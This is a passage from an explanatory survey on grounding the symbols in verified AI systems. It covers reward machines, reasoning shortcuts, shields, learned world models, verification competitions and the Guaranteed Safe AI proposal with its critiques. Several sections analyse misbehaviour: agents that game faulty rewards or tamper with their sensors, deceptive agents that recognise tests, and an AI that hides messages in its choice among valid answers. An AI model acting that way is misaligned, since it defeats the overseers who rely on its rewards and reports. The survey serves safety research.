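- **Label the concepts.** If the training data includes every combination and people label every concept in it, only the intended mapping fits.
- **Separate the concepts.** If the report on each concept can depend only on that concept, 27 mappings fall to one. But suppose pedestrians appear in training only when the light is red. A pedestrian detector that never fires then fits just as well, so there are two.
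- **Train on several tasks.** Adding the ambulance's rule, under which only pedestrians matter, cuts 27 to four. All four report pedestrians correctly, and they differ only in whether they report a red light correctly when a pedestrian is present.

The experiments broadly match the theory. On a task where the answer depends on whether three bits add up to an odd number, all the near-perfect models had learned shortcuts, even though the data included every combination of bits. On a task that involved adding two digits, between 83% and 100% of the near-perfect models had learned shortcuts. When the researchers forced the networks to handle each concept separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks.

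Incomplete data was harder to deal with. In one test, the networks trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each made up of two even digits or two odd ones. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Three systems scored between 85 and 99 on the sums but below 1 on the digits, although all of them handled the digits separately. No single remedy worked reliably. Combining some direct labels with a penalty for ignoring digits raised the digit scores to 88, 42 and 99.

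The most worrying result comes from real driving images with 21 concepts. Marconato and colleagues used a system that guarantees compliance with the traffic rules it is given. It scored 71 on driving decisions and 39 on the concepts behind them. Supervising the concepts directly raised the concept score to 61 and lowered the decision score to 68. Full supervision identifies the right mapping in theory, but the labels for left turns were poor, and the network still misidentified many concepts.

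Designers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents software that checks whether a set of rules permits only the intended meanings. In one example, a network sorts images into four classes that should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the first and last classes add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight one-to-one assignments of numbers to classes satisfy both rules. Fixing the meaning of one class leaves two assignments, and fixing one from the other pair leaves only the intended one. The problem is coNP-complete, so the check may become intractable for large sets of rules. Even if only the intended meanings fit the rules, the network still has to learn them.

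*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) examines the same question for reward machines. The agent knows the machine but not what its symbols look like, and has to learn the labelling function from the rewards. One task is to visit a pickaxe, some lava and a door in any order, in a grid that also has a gem and empty cells. The rewards can't distinguish the three targets, so their names can be swapped in six ways. They can't distinguish a gem from an empty cell either, so each of those two can take either name, which gives four options. Multiplying these gives 24 renamings, out of 3,125 possible ones, that fit every possible run. Across the paper's tasks, an average of 27 renamings fitted for one group and 6 for a harder group that included things to avoid. The agents still earned almost as much reward as agents given the correct labels.

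The coffee machine does better by this test. If exactly one of "coffee", "office", "decoration" and "none of these" is true at each step, no renaming fits every run, because only coffee followed by the office earns a reward and only a decoration ends the run without one. But the robot would learn these meanings slowly, because most early runs earn no reward. Umili and colleagues found that the symbols are hard to learn from such sparse rewards, so they added intermediate ones. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) uses their method to learn the labelling function for agents that follow many different LTL instructions. In either case, something that can already detect when a vase has broken must supply the correct rewards during training.

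### When the policy seeks out the errors

A test set measures how often a classifier is wrong on typical images, but training a policy on the classifier's outputs changes which images are typical. Suppose a building has 1,000 squares and the classifier is right about "coffee" on all but one, where it mistakes an umbrella stand near the office for the coffee machine. A robot that wanders at random is on that square about 0.1% of the time.

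A trained robot will deliberately go past the umbrella stand, which the classifier mistakes for the coffee machine. If the route past the real coffee machine delivers on the twelfth move, it is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, while a route past the umbrella stand that delivers on the fourth is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. The best policy therefore takes an empty cup to the office every time, even though the classifier is 99.9% accurate across the building and the reward machine passes every check.

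Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, would count this as gaming a faulty reward, because the robot only visits a place that earns reward by mistake. They use "tampering" for cases where the agent actively changes how the reports relate to the world. In their example, an agent on a grid earns reward for each diamond its camera shows in a goal area. By visiting a certain square, it can add a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the lens. It earns the most by covering its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The office robot could similarly hold a photograph of the office door in front of its camera.

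Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to do this if it can cause the change and the change raises the reward it observes. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent may have this incentive. The incentive is weaker if the robot navigates with the same camera that determines its reward, because covering the lens also blinds the robot. Using a separate camera for the reward removes this deterrent.

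They propose two remedies. The first bases the reward on the full history of actions and observations, so a robot that fetched the photograph first would get no reward. They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But the function in their proof rewards only that exact policy, and a designer who already knew the policy wouldn't need to train the robot.

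The second remedy bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the current image. An agent with a good world model would still predict that there is no office behind the photograph. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its world model if the reward function is fixed, nothing outside the agent depends directly on the model, and the agent plans as if it will always use its present model. However, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If they are a neural network's internal numbers, somebody has to do a grounding check on those numbers instead of on images.

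These results are all theoretical. Li and colleagues didn't measure the effect in their experiments either, because they trained their agents on the true rewards. Their car reversed through red lights because of a wrong belief, and no classifier rewarded it for that. The closest evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who found that a planner can do worse the longer it searches using a flawed world model. A policy trained on a classifier's outputs could similarly exploit the classifier's errors, though the size of the effect could be quite different.

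### Allowing for a known margin of error

A shield can allow for mistakes in perception if somebody can bound them. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of possible answers. Engineers run the classifier on labelled images that it didn't train on, and adjust the size of the sets until they contain the true answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. For example, if the set includes states where the robot is one square from a vase and states where it is two squares away, an action must be safe at both distances.

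Scarbro and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. With their shield, the robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with a shield that relied on the classifier's single best answer. But larger sets of possible states leave fewer actions that are safe in all of them, and the robot gets stuck when there are none. At 95% the robot seldom got stuck, and it completed more runs than with the single-answer shield. At 99% and above it got stuck so often that it completed fewer, though getting stuck is mostly a nuisance for a robot that can stop and call someone.

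The 95% applies to each image. If misses were independent, a run of 30 images would have about a 79% chance of including at least one set that left out the truth. A miss leads to an accident only if the shield then permits a dangerous action. The figure also holds only if new images resemble the calibration images, which the researchers collected by placing the robot at random. In use, a policy determines where the robot goes and therefore which images it encounters, so the umbrella stand could be very rare in calibration but appear on every delivery. Scarbro and colleagues suggest recalibrating repeatedly on images from the shielded robot's own runs, but they leave this, and any proof that the whole system is safe, to future work.

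Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, get a stronger result by assuming a firmer bound. They train an object detector to locate only the objects that matter for safety, using one picture of each object pasted onto a background in many positions. Given equations for how things move, a theorem prover establishes in advance which actions are safe. During training, the system checks each action against the detected positions and replaces an unsafe action with a random safe one. The policy still receives the full image.

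Their simplest example is a vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle. If d is the reported distance, ε the margin for error in that distance, v the speed, B the strongest braking and T the time between decisions, the vehicle may choose acceleration a only if

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv).

Suppose the office robot moves at 1 metre per second, can brake at 1 metre per second squared and decides every half second. To keep its speed (a = 0), it needs d − ε to be more than 1 metre, because it would cover half a metre before its next decision and another half metre while braking. If the camera can be wrong by up to 20 centimetres, the robot must start braking when the reported distance falls to 1.2 metres.

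Hunt and colleagues tested the method in four simple simulated environments. A standard deep learning algorithm took between 3,733 and 13,983 unsafe actions during training, and their system took none. Their system earned about the same reward as the standard algorithm in three environments and nearly twice as much in the fourth, a cruise-control task. The constraints prevented collisions even in an environment where hitting an obstacle created extra rubbish that the agent could earn reward by clearing up.

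Hunt and colleagues' safety theorem assumes that the detector places every relevant object within ε of its true position, that the equations are correct, and that the agent starts safely and always has a safe action available. They call these assumptions mild, which seems fair for their environments, where the detector had to find a few coloured shapes. That description is much less plausible for an office, where the detector might miss a glass vase altogether. A missed vase has no reported position, so no margin for error covers it. Nobody has proved that the detector stays within ε, so the grounding still has to be checked by testing.

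Some failures of perception can be detected. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a classifier report its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable along with "true" or "false", and report "unknown" when those conditions fail. The robot could then stop if its lens were dirty or the lights went out. This wouldn't help if the classifier reported with high confidence that there was nothing on the floor where the glass vase stands.

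## What survives when the symbols themselves are learned?

A network may learn to recognize broken vases, but so far a person has still written the reward machine and chosen the word "decoration". Software can also infer the reward machine from experience, work out what the propositions refer to, invent its own propositions, or write the world model in which they appear. Each of these saves labor but removes something that a person could previously vouch for.

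### Inferring the machine

Suppose the office robot can detect "coffee", "office" and "decoration" but doesn't know how they combine into a task. After each attempt it learns whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time, and it looks for a reward machine that explains these outcomes. Earlier methods revise the machine as soon as one history contradicts it. This doesn't work when sensors are unreliable, because the contradiction may come from a bad reading.

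In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues present Prob-IRM, a method that allows for bad readings. It first turns each reading into a probability. If two of a building's 108 squares have coffee machines and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, the chance that there really is coffee when the sensor fires is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) ≈ 0.65.

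The figure is low because few squares have coffee. A history is then a list of such probabilities, one for each proposition at each step.

Prob-IRM samples ten definite histories from each uncertain one and passes them to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system that searches for a short set of logical rules to explain a set of examples. Each example carries a penalty, which is larger for histories that appear often in the samples. ILASP chooses the machine with the lowest total of rule length plus penalties for unexplained examples, so it can leave an improbable history unexplained instead of adding a rule for it.

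As the robot acts, the software tracks the probability of each state of the learned machine and feeds these probabilities to the policy network. When an episode ends, the software computes −log p, where p is the probability it had given to the actual outcome. If the average of these values since the last revision exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a p of about 55%, ILASP searches for a new machine. The new machine replaces the old one only if it scores better.

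Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with agents that had a handwritten machine and with recurrent networks, which have a memory but no machine. On random office maps, Prob-IRM matched the handwritten machine at fetching coffee and at fetching both coffee and mail, even when the sensors for those items were right only 80% of the time. The recurrent networks never reliably completed an office task. In a continuous world of drifting coloured balls, they learned two tasks more slowly than Prob-IRM and made no progress on a third. Prob-IRM's main weakness was long tasks. With 80% accurate sensors, its agents did well when they had to visit three places in a fixed order, worse with four and very badly with five, because error-free records of success become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer.

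### A machine that leaves out the coffee

All the internal checks for a handwritten reward machine also work on a learned one. But a learned machine is a hypothesis about the task, and the data may not settle whether it is right. Parac and colleagues give the example of a building where the robot can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine. Every successful history then includes coffee, so the shortest reward machine that fits the data rewards the robot for reaching the office and doesn't require coffee. That reward machine fits every history the robot could collect in the building. If builders add a second door to the office, the robot can enter without coffee and earn its full reward.

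This resembles the CoinRun agent's mistake, except that here the error is in the written objective, where anyone who reads the learned machine can see that coffee is missing. Readability matters more when software writes the objective, because nobody has thought about the rules until someone reads them. Software can help the reader by listing short histories that the machine would accept but that cannot happen in the building, such as "office" without "coffee". Parac and colleagues mention a method that does this up to a chosen length, but say that the right length depends on the task and is hard to choose.

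The preference for short machines can also drop half of an objective. Suppose the task is to visit either A or B, and ILASP selects the machine with the lowest score. A rule for each place adds 6 to the score, and leaving every example unexplained would add 10. If half the successful histories visit A and half visit B, a machine that accepts only A scores 6 + 5 = 11 and the correct machine scores 12, so ILASP selects the wrong one. As the mix of histories shifts, it can switch endlessly between "A" and "B", although the thousandth switch would need more than 10⁸⁷ histories. The main experiments used a total penalty of 3,200, so an extra rule adds little by comparison. Still, Prob-IRM tolerates noise by giving up the convergence guarantee of the method it builds on, which is guaranteed to converge because it must explain every example.

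In one test the learned machine did better than the handwritten one. All the relevant sensors were noisy, and the handwritten machine counted the task as complete if "coffee" and "office" were both true at once. False readings gradually raised its estimated probability of success until episodes ended early. In the learned machine, that probability rose more slowly. A learned machine's rules therefore partly reflect the faults of the sensors, so someone who read them as a plain statement of the task could be misled.

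### Symbols without names

To train their neural reward machines, which learn what a handwritten machine's symbols look like, Umili and colleagues write the machine as matrices. Let pⱼ be the network's probability that the current image shows symbol j, let Tⱼ be the matrix of transitions that symbol j causes, and let q be a row of probabilities over the machine's states. At each step,

new q = p₁(qT₁) + p₂(qT₂) + p₃(qT₃) + …

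If the coffee machine is certainly in state u₀ and the network gives "coffee" a probability of 0.8, the new q assigns u₁ a probability of 0.8. The software predicts the reward from q and adjusts the network to bring the prediction closer to the reward the agent received. Agents trained this way did much better than recurrent networks, especially on tasks with something to avoid.

In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) also removed the handwritten machine. Their system learns the matrices along with the network, and the designer sets only the number of symbols and states. Logic-based learning calls this invention of symbols that nobody supplied predicate invention. On the same kinds of task, with five symbols and either five or thirty states, these agents generally earned more reward than recurrent networks. Dewidar and Umili call their method far more explainable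 than ordinary deep learning because the machine is finite and compact, but their experiments measured only reward, not whether anyone could explain a learned machine. They also gave the software the correct number of symbols, which they admit is unrealistic.

Suppose the office robot learns such a machine, and a model checker proves that once p₃ has been true, the machine never gives another reward. The proof is valid, but the staff can't tell from it whether p₃ means breaking a vase, leaving the building or running out of battery.

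More training data would not supply the name, because the formula above is a sum and its terms can come in any order. Swapping p₂ with p₃ in the network's outputs, and T₂ with T₃, leaves every predicted reward unchanged. Five symbols allow 120 such orderings, all of which fit any data equally well. A handwritten machine rules out most of these because its matrices are fixed.

Some checks don't require the symbols to have names. For example, a search can still establish that no cycle in the machine yields reward forever. To learn more, somebody has to look through images for which the network outputs p₃ and guess what they have in common. There may be no simple answer, because p₃ could cover both broken vases and one dim corner of the corridor if the robot's rewards never depended on the difference.

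A proof about a learned machine may also describe an idealized version of the machine rather than the one in use. The method pushes the probabilities in the matrices towards 0 and 1, but they may not reach those values. Suppose the proof assumes that the machine never leaves a certain state, but in the actual matrices 1% of the probability leaks out of that state at every step. After 100 steps, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is left.

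A pretrained model can also supply the names. A concept bottleneck model bases its decisions on concepts that people have defined and usually labelled by hand. In the "label-free" versions that Marra and colleagues discuss, pretrained language and vision models generate the concepts and attach them to a network's internal representations. This saves labelling, but the new system can inherit the pretrained models' errors. A general-purpose model might classify posters and fairy lights as decorations but miss a plain glass vase. The proof would then read "no reward after a decoration breaks", which is arguably worse than a proof about p₃, because the name "p₃" doesn't mislead readers about what was proved. Marra and colleagues also describe systems in which users correct individual concept reports, but this works only for concepts that users understand.

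### World models written as code

Planners and behaviour proofs need a world model, and language models can now write one as a program. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early example. Its agent records what happens when it acts, and a language model writes Python functions that predict the next state and the reward. If the predictions don't match the records, the language model repairs the code. The program must also be optimistic, meaning the program predicts that some plan will earn reward, so that an agent that hasn't yet found any reward has somewhere to look. Tang and colleagues found that their agent needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and could adapt to a new environment by editing its code. WorldCoder assumes a deterministic world, but *CASSANDRA* (2026) learns programs for worlds that involve chance.

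Code has advantages over a neural world model. People can read it, it gives the same answer every time, and, as *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out, it permits formal verification. But WorldCoder's program includes the reward function, so the objective becomes a guess that the language model fits to experience. People can read that guess in the code, but they still have to compare it with what the staff want.

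Most later systems look for errors by replaying recorded experience. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a game's written rules and records of five plays, and had it write code for the game. Their software turned every recorded move into a test of the code. When a test failed, the error message went back to the language model, which tried again until all the tests passed or it reached its limit on calls. This produced accurate code for all five games without hidden information. For four of the five games with hidden information, the code passed every test, but in three of those it still got up to 2% of new moves wrong. The exception was gin rummy, which has an elaborate scoring procedure. After 500 calls to the language model, its code was still wrong on more than a fifth of new moves.

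The harm from a 2% error rate depends on which moves are wrong. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) studied a small board game with a tie-break rule that decides 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A code model that omitted this rule passed its tests with a perfect score and was right about more than 98% of the states its planner visited. An equivalent agent still won only 40% of its games against an opponent with the full rules, compared with about 50% in a fair match.

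If a rule comes up in a random run with probability r, the chance that N random runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Twenty random games would miss the tie-break rule about 60% of the time, and 100 games about 8% of the time. If an office lift jams in one random run out of 1,000, 100 test runs would miss the fault about 90% of the time. If good plans tend to use the lift, a planner would run into the fault more often than random testing does.

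When a game's written rules left out the tie-break, the language models that Aguilar Martín tested failed to infer it, even from extra examples chosen to show it. Testing the code in situations a competent planner would reach worked much better. In another game, which he built by hand, 2,000 random runs missed an error, but replacing one of them with a run by a trusted planner exposed it. However, that planner already had the correct rules, and nobody has a correct set of rules for a whole office.

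Code models can be very accurate when people can state the rules exactly. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), code for three known worlds reproduced all 24 test runs of 20 steps without an error, and the paper limits its claims to worlds of this kind. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that a complete verifier generally isn't available for an unfamiliar world. Without one, the agent can check only that its program agrees with what it has seen.

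### When the concepts change

A code world model changes as the agent learns, and this can affect the agent's goal as well as its predictions. Suppose the office robot's first program stores "has coffee" as true or false, and the robot's goal is to reach the office while "has coffee" is true. After a few spills, the language model rewrites the program, replacing "has coffee" with the volume and temperature of the liquid in the cup. The written goal doesn't settle whether two cold spoonfuls count as coffee, because the old program never had to distinguish them from a full hot cup.

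Programmers may define an agent's goal over the states of one ontology, the set of states and objects the agent uses to model the world. If the agent then adopts a better ontology, the goal assigns no value to the new states, and the agent can't plan until the goal is translated. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

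A goal defined purely by sensor readings avoids the crisis, since the sensors stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world, and the readings are only a proxy for it that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His own method matches each new state to the old states it most resembles. It looks for a map from new states to old and another from old to new, so that either model can replace the other when predicting movements and observations. Each new state then gets the average value of its matching old states, weighted by the strength of each match.

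He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map his program found was roughly this:

| New square | Old counterpart | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal was old square 3 |
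|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method matches the new middle square to two old squares because neither match works alone. If the new square were matched only to old square 2, the map would predict that a step left leads to the left end. In the real corridor, that step leads to new square 2, from which neither end is visible. Matching it only to old square 3 causes the same mistake on the right. The method sets no limit on the penalty for a map that treats something that happens as impossible, so it splits the match between the two.

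With the original goal, the agent still aims for the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc didn't test. "Old square 3" could have meant "one step from the right-hand end" or "third from the left", which are now different squares. The map gives full value to the first and half value to the second. Nothing in either model determines whether that is what the programmers meant. If the third square mattered because a coffee machine stood there, someone has to find out where the machine is.

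De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and intractable for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models or an agent whose sensors change, and his search converged on different maps from different starting points. More fundamentally, the method compares only how states behave and look, not why people valued them. If a full cup and an empty one look alike to the robot and make no difference to how it moves, the method would probably match both to "has coffee" and give both full value.

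*Natural Latents* (2025) partly answers this question by giving conditions under which a concept is sure to survive a change of theory. For example, whether the office coffee machine is on can be learned from either its light or its hum, and once someone knows that it is on, the light gives no further information about the hum. The paper proves that when a concept has both properties, and the old theory predicted the observations correctly, any new theory that explains how those observations are connected must contain a translation of the concept. So a goal about the machine being on would probably carry over, but much of what the staff care about, such as whether the coffee is good enough, may not have these properties.

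Engineers can also repeat validation whenever the concepts change. They could run the old and new versions of the goal on the same recorded deliveries and ask the staff to judge the cases where the results differ. The need to revalidate is easy to spot if a change removes a variable that the goal refers to, because the program crashes. Engineers could more easily overlook a change that keeps the name "has coffee" but makes it true whenever a cup is under the spout.

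## How large and how open a world can the checks cover?

Most of the checks so far used an office small enough for a computer to search completely. A real building is too large for that, and it is also open, meaning that things happen in it that nobody put into the model.

Large worlds are hard to check because the number of possible cases multiplies. Twenty propositions allow about a million combinations of true and false, and 40 allow about a trillion. A behaviour check also has to track both where the robot is and how much of its task it has done, so the number of cases grows with the size of the environment multiplied by the size of the specification.

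Suppose a robot must visit 20 rooms in any order, in a building of 10,000 squares. The LTL formula is short, with one "eventually" per room. But a machine that tracks progress through the formula needs a state for each possible set of visited rooms, which makes 2²⁰ states, or about a million. Since the robot can be on any of the 10,000 squares in each state, there are about 10 billion cases. A checker that handles a million cases per second needs about three hours. Adding a second robot to share the work multiplies the cases by 10,000, so the check takes more than three years. If the building also has ten doors that may each be open or closed, the check takes about 3,400 years.

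Software can often handle many cases at once, for instance by treating all the squares of an empty corridor alike, but only if the problem has such regularities. Shields have the same difficulty because engineers compute them from a similar combination of rule and environment. Marzari and colleagues write that shields have so far worked mainly in small, discrete environments. The water tank's game, for example, has 602 states.

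### Following a neural policy through time

When a neural network controls a machine whose position and speed vary continuously, the possible states can't be checked one by one, so the usual tools follow a whole region of states at once. They start with every state the machine might begin in and calculate a range that must contain every command the network could give. From that they calculate a region that must contain every state the machine could be in a moment later, then repeat the process.

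Each region is usually a little too large, because the exact one would be too complicated to compute. If each step added 1% to the region's width, the region would be about 1.6 times its true width after 50 steps and about 145 times after 500. By then it would probably overlap with something forbidden, even if the real machine never went near it.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition for these tools. Four tools took part in 2026, and these are some of the 12 tasks:

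| Task | Network | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance when the car ahead brakes | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 seconds | All four tools found a proof in under 4 seconds |
| Drive past an obstacle to a goal | 2 layers of 64 | 6 seconds | One tool took 7 minutes for an ordinary controller and 2 seconds for one trained to be robust |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height and hold it there | 3 layers of 64 | 5 seconds | One tool took 33 seconds, another took 58 minutes and a third failed |
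| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 2 layers of 256 | 40 seconds | No tool found a proof |

No network in the competition had more than about a thousand neurons. The quadrotor has 12 state variables and makes 50 decisions over the five-second task, yet the tool that took 58 minutes had to split the starting region into 1,024 pieces. The tool that failed could handle only a starting region a hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume. On a pole-balancing task with 500 decisions, only one tool succeeded, and it did so after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its width in every dimension.

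The spacecraft's controller seems to obey its speed limit in simulations, but the tools are bad at handling how that limit depends on the craft's distance from its target. The tools solved essentially the same tasks as in 2025, although one became two to four times faster on several. The obstacle task is more encouraging because training the controller for robustness made one tool's proof about 180 times faster.

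Tools can check much larger networks if they examine one decision at a time. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* on test networks ranging from 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 138 million. In the main track, which left out the largest network, the winning tool settled 2,575 questions, 1,493 of them with a proof and the rest with a counterexample.

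Each of those questions is narrow, though. One group of tests checks whether networks that recognize indoor objects for a robot give the same answer when the camera moves very slightly, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre. If each proof covers that distance both forward and backward, one metre of travel requires 50,000 proofs, and these cover only one direction of travel and one arrangement of the room.

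The tools also make mistakes. Kaulen and colleagues counted five results from the tool that placed second as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. They also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded numbers differently. In the longer term, they want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

According to Manganaris and colleagues, the complexity that has made learned robot policies useful also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them. Marzari and colleagues say that policies with a memory, teams of agents and transformers (the type of network behind language models) remain open problems, because the behavior of such a policy depends on a whole history and not just on the current input.

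### Proving less

Limiting a proof to a short period saves computation. Every proof in the table covers only a few seconds, so none of them rules out a crash one second later. Engineers can sometimes extend a short proof indefinitely. If every run that starts in some region is back inside it five seconds later, without doing anything wrong on the way, the same proof applies again. The argument about the water tank's decision tree worked this way. The quadrotor result doesn't, because the flights start at heights between −0.4 and 0.4 and end outside that range, between 0.94 and 1.06. Checking only a short period also misses mistakes whose effects come later, as when Pac-Man's shield, which checked ten steps ahead, let the ghosts surround him.

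Another way is to sample cases instead of covering all of them. In one comparison by Marzari and colleagues, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map all the inputs for which an aircraft collision-avoidance network gives an unsafe output. A sampling method took 0.3 seconds and found about 90% of that region, with an error of 0.06%. Such a map is very useful for deciding where a policy needs more training, but it can't rule out a particular failure, which may lie in the roughly 10% that the sampling missed.

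Sampling whole runs gives a bound on how often a system fails. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of covering its first million without a failure. With 95% confidence, the testers can claim only that the rate is below about three per million miles.

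The bound also assumes that later conditions resemble the test. Other drivers, for example, might become more aggressive around autonomous cars as the cars become familiar. A deceptive agent that recognizes tests is a worse problem. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that tests alone can rule out such an agent, which is one reason they want guarantees based on an explicit model of the world.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

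Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal by 17 authors including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, needs three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The AI system can be a black box.

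For the office robot, the world model would cover the floor plan, the motors and the people in the building. The specification might allow one broken vase per 10,000 deliveries. The verifier would check each plan before the robot carried it out and block any that didn't meet the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 0 there is no explicit model, only assumptions hidden in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can read. At level 3, experts have audited the whole model, and at level 4, someone has proved that it is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Specifications have a separate scale, from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A level 4 specification is a logical formula whose concepts come from neural networks. The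 specification for the office robot with a camera that detects "decoration" is at this level, so it would still need a grounding check.

The proposal allows for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the robot makes one decision per second and ε is one in a million, the guarantee is about 97% for an eight-hour day, but only about 0.07% for a year of 250 working days. The guarantee soon becomes useless unless ε is extremely small or somebody keeps renewing the proof. A low guarantee doesn't mean that the robot will probably fail, since most errors in a model are harmless. ε is also an estimate about the world, which no proof can supply.

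### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objected to this part of the plan in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that the proposal hasn't solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit". Its supporters now have to show that the world model matches reality closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also dismissed the idea of verifying a language model's weights, since even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too big for verification tools.

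Another critic, Andrew Dickson, points to the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that its onboard software was free of certain faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers both critics by accepting that every guarantee is about a model, but arguing that the model only needs to be sound, not exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature always stays below 50, even though it doesn't predict the actual temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, by listing everything a person might do and requiring the proof to hold for all of it.

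To avoid bumping into a visitor, the robot can assume that people in the office move at no more than 2 metres per second in any direction, without predicting where the visitor is going. Half a second after the robot last saw the visitor, the visitor must be within 1 metre of that spot. After ten seconds the distance is 20 metres, which may cover the whole office, and then the only safe plan is to stand still. A sound model of people is therefore easy to write, but it quickly becomes too cautious to be useful unless the robot can look again and revise its plan.

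The reply therefore relies on short horizons and a simple backup controller. While the neural policy controls the system, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the next couple of steps. If it can't show this, the backup takes over immediately. For the office robot, the backup could be a braking routine. This works well where stopping is safe and the danger is physical. It helps much less with an agent that has sent a misleading email, because nothing can recall the email once somebody has read it.

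The sharpest disagreement concerns DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who later joined the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, had suggested requiring DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a cruder test, which would check only whether any protein of a new virus could help it enter a human cell. By the paper's own account, this test is beyond current abilities. It would also wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, and it uses a narrower meaning of "safe" than the original suggestion did, since a virus that can't infect people might still destroy a crop.

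Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that good world models must be possible. An AI system dangerous enough to escape human control would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate prediction of the relevant parts of the world must be feasible. This doesn't quite establish that a model suitable for a safety proof is possible. The dangerous system's knowledge could be spread across its weights, where nobody can audit it, and they accept that a readable model of human behaviour may be inaccurate. A safety proof also has to cover every route an attacker could take, while the attacker needs to predict only one that works.

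They are more convincing when they say that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This helps even though the difficulty remains, because people can read and criticize the assumptions. How much it helps depends on the domain. The reply recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well, but concedes that it is a poor fit for chatbots because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended language.

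The reply also gives up on verifying the AI's goals. It describes Guaranteed Safe AI as containment for a system whose intentions may be bad. Such a system could hide a message even in a harmless-looking answer. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the AI can convey 10 bits of information by choosing one of them. The reply proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can convey only a single bit, by giving the answer or withholding it. Few practical tasks have just one acceptable answer, but the reply would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can convey. Both versions check the AI's behaviour and are designed to work without checking its goals.

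### ARIA changes course

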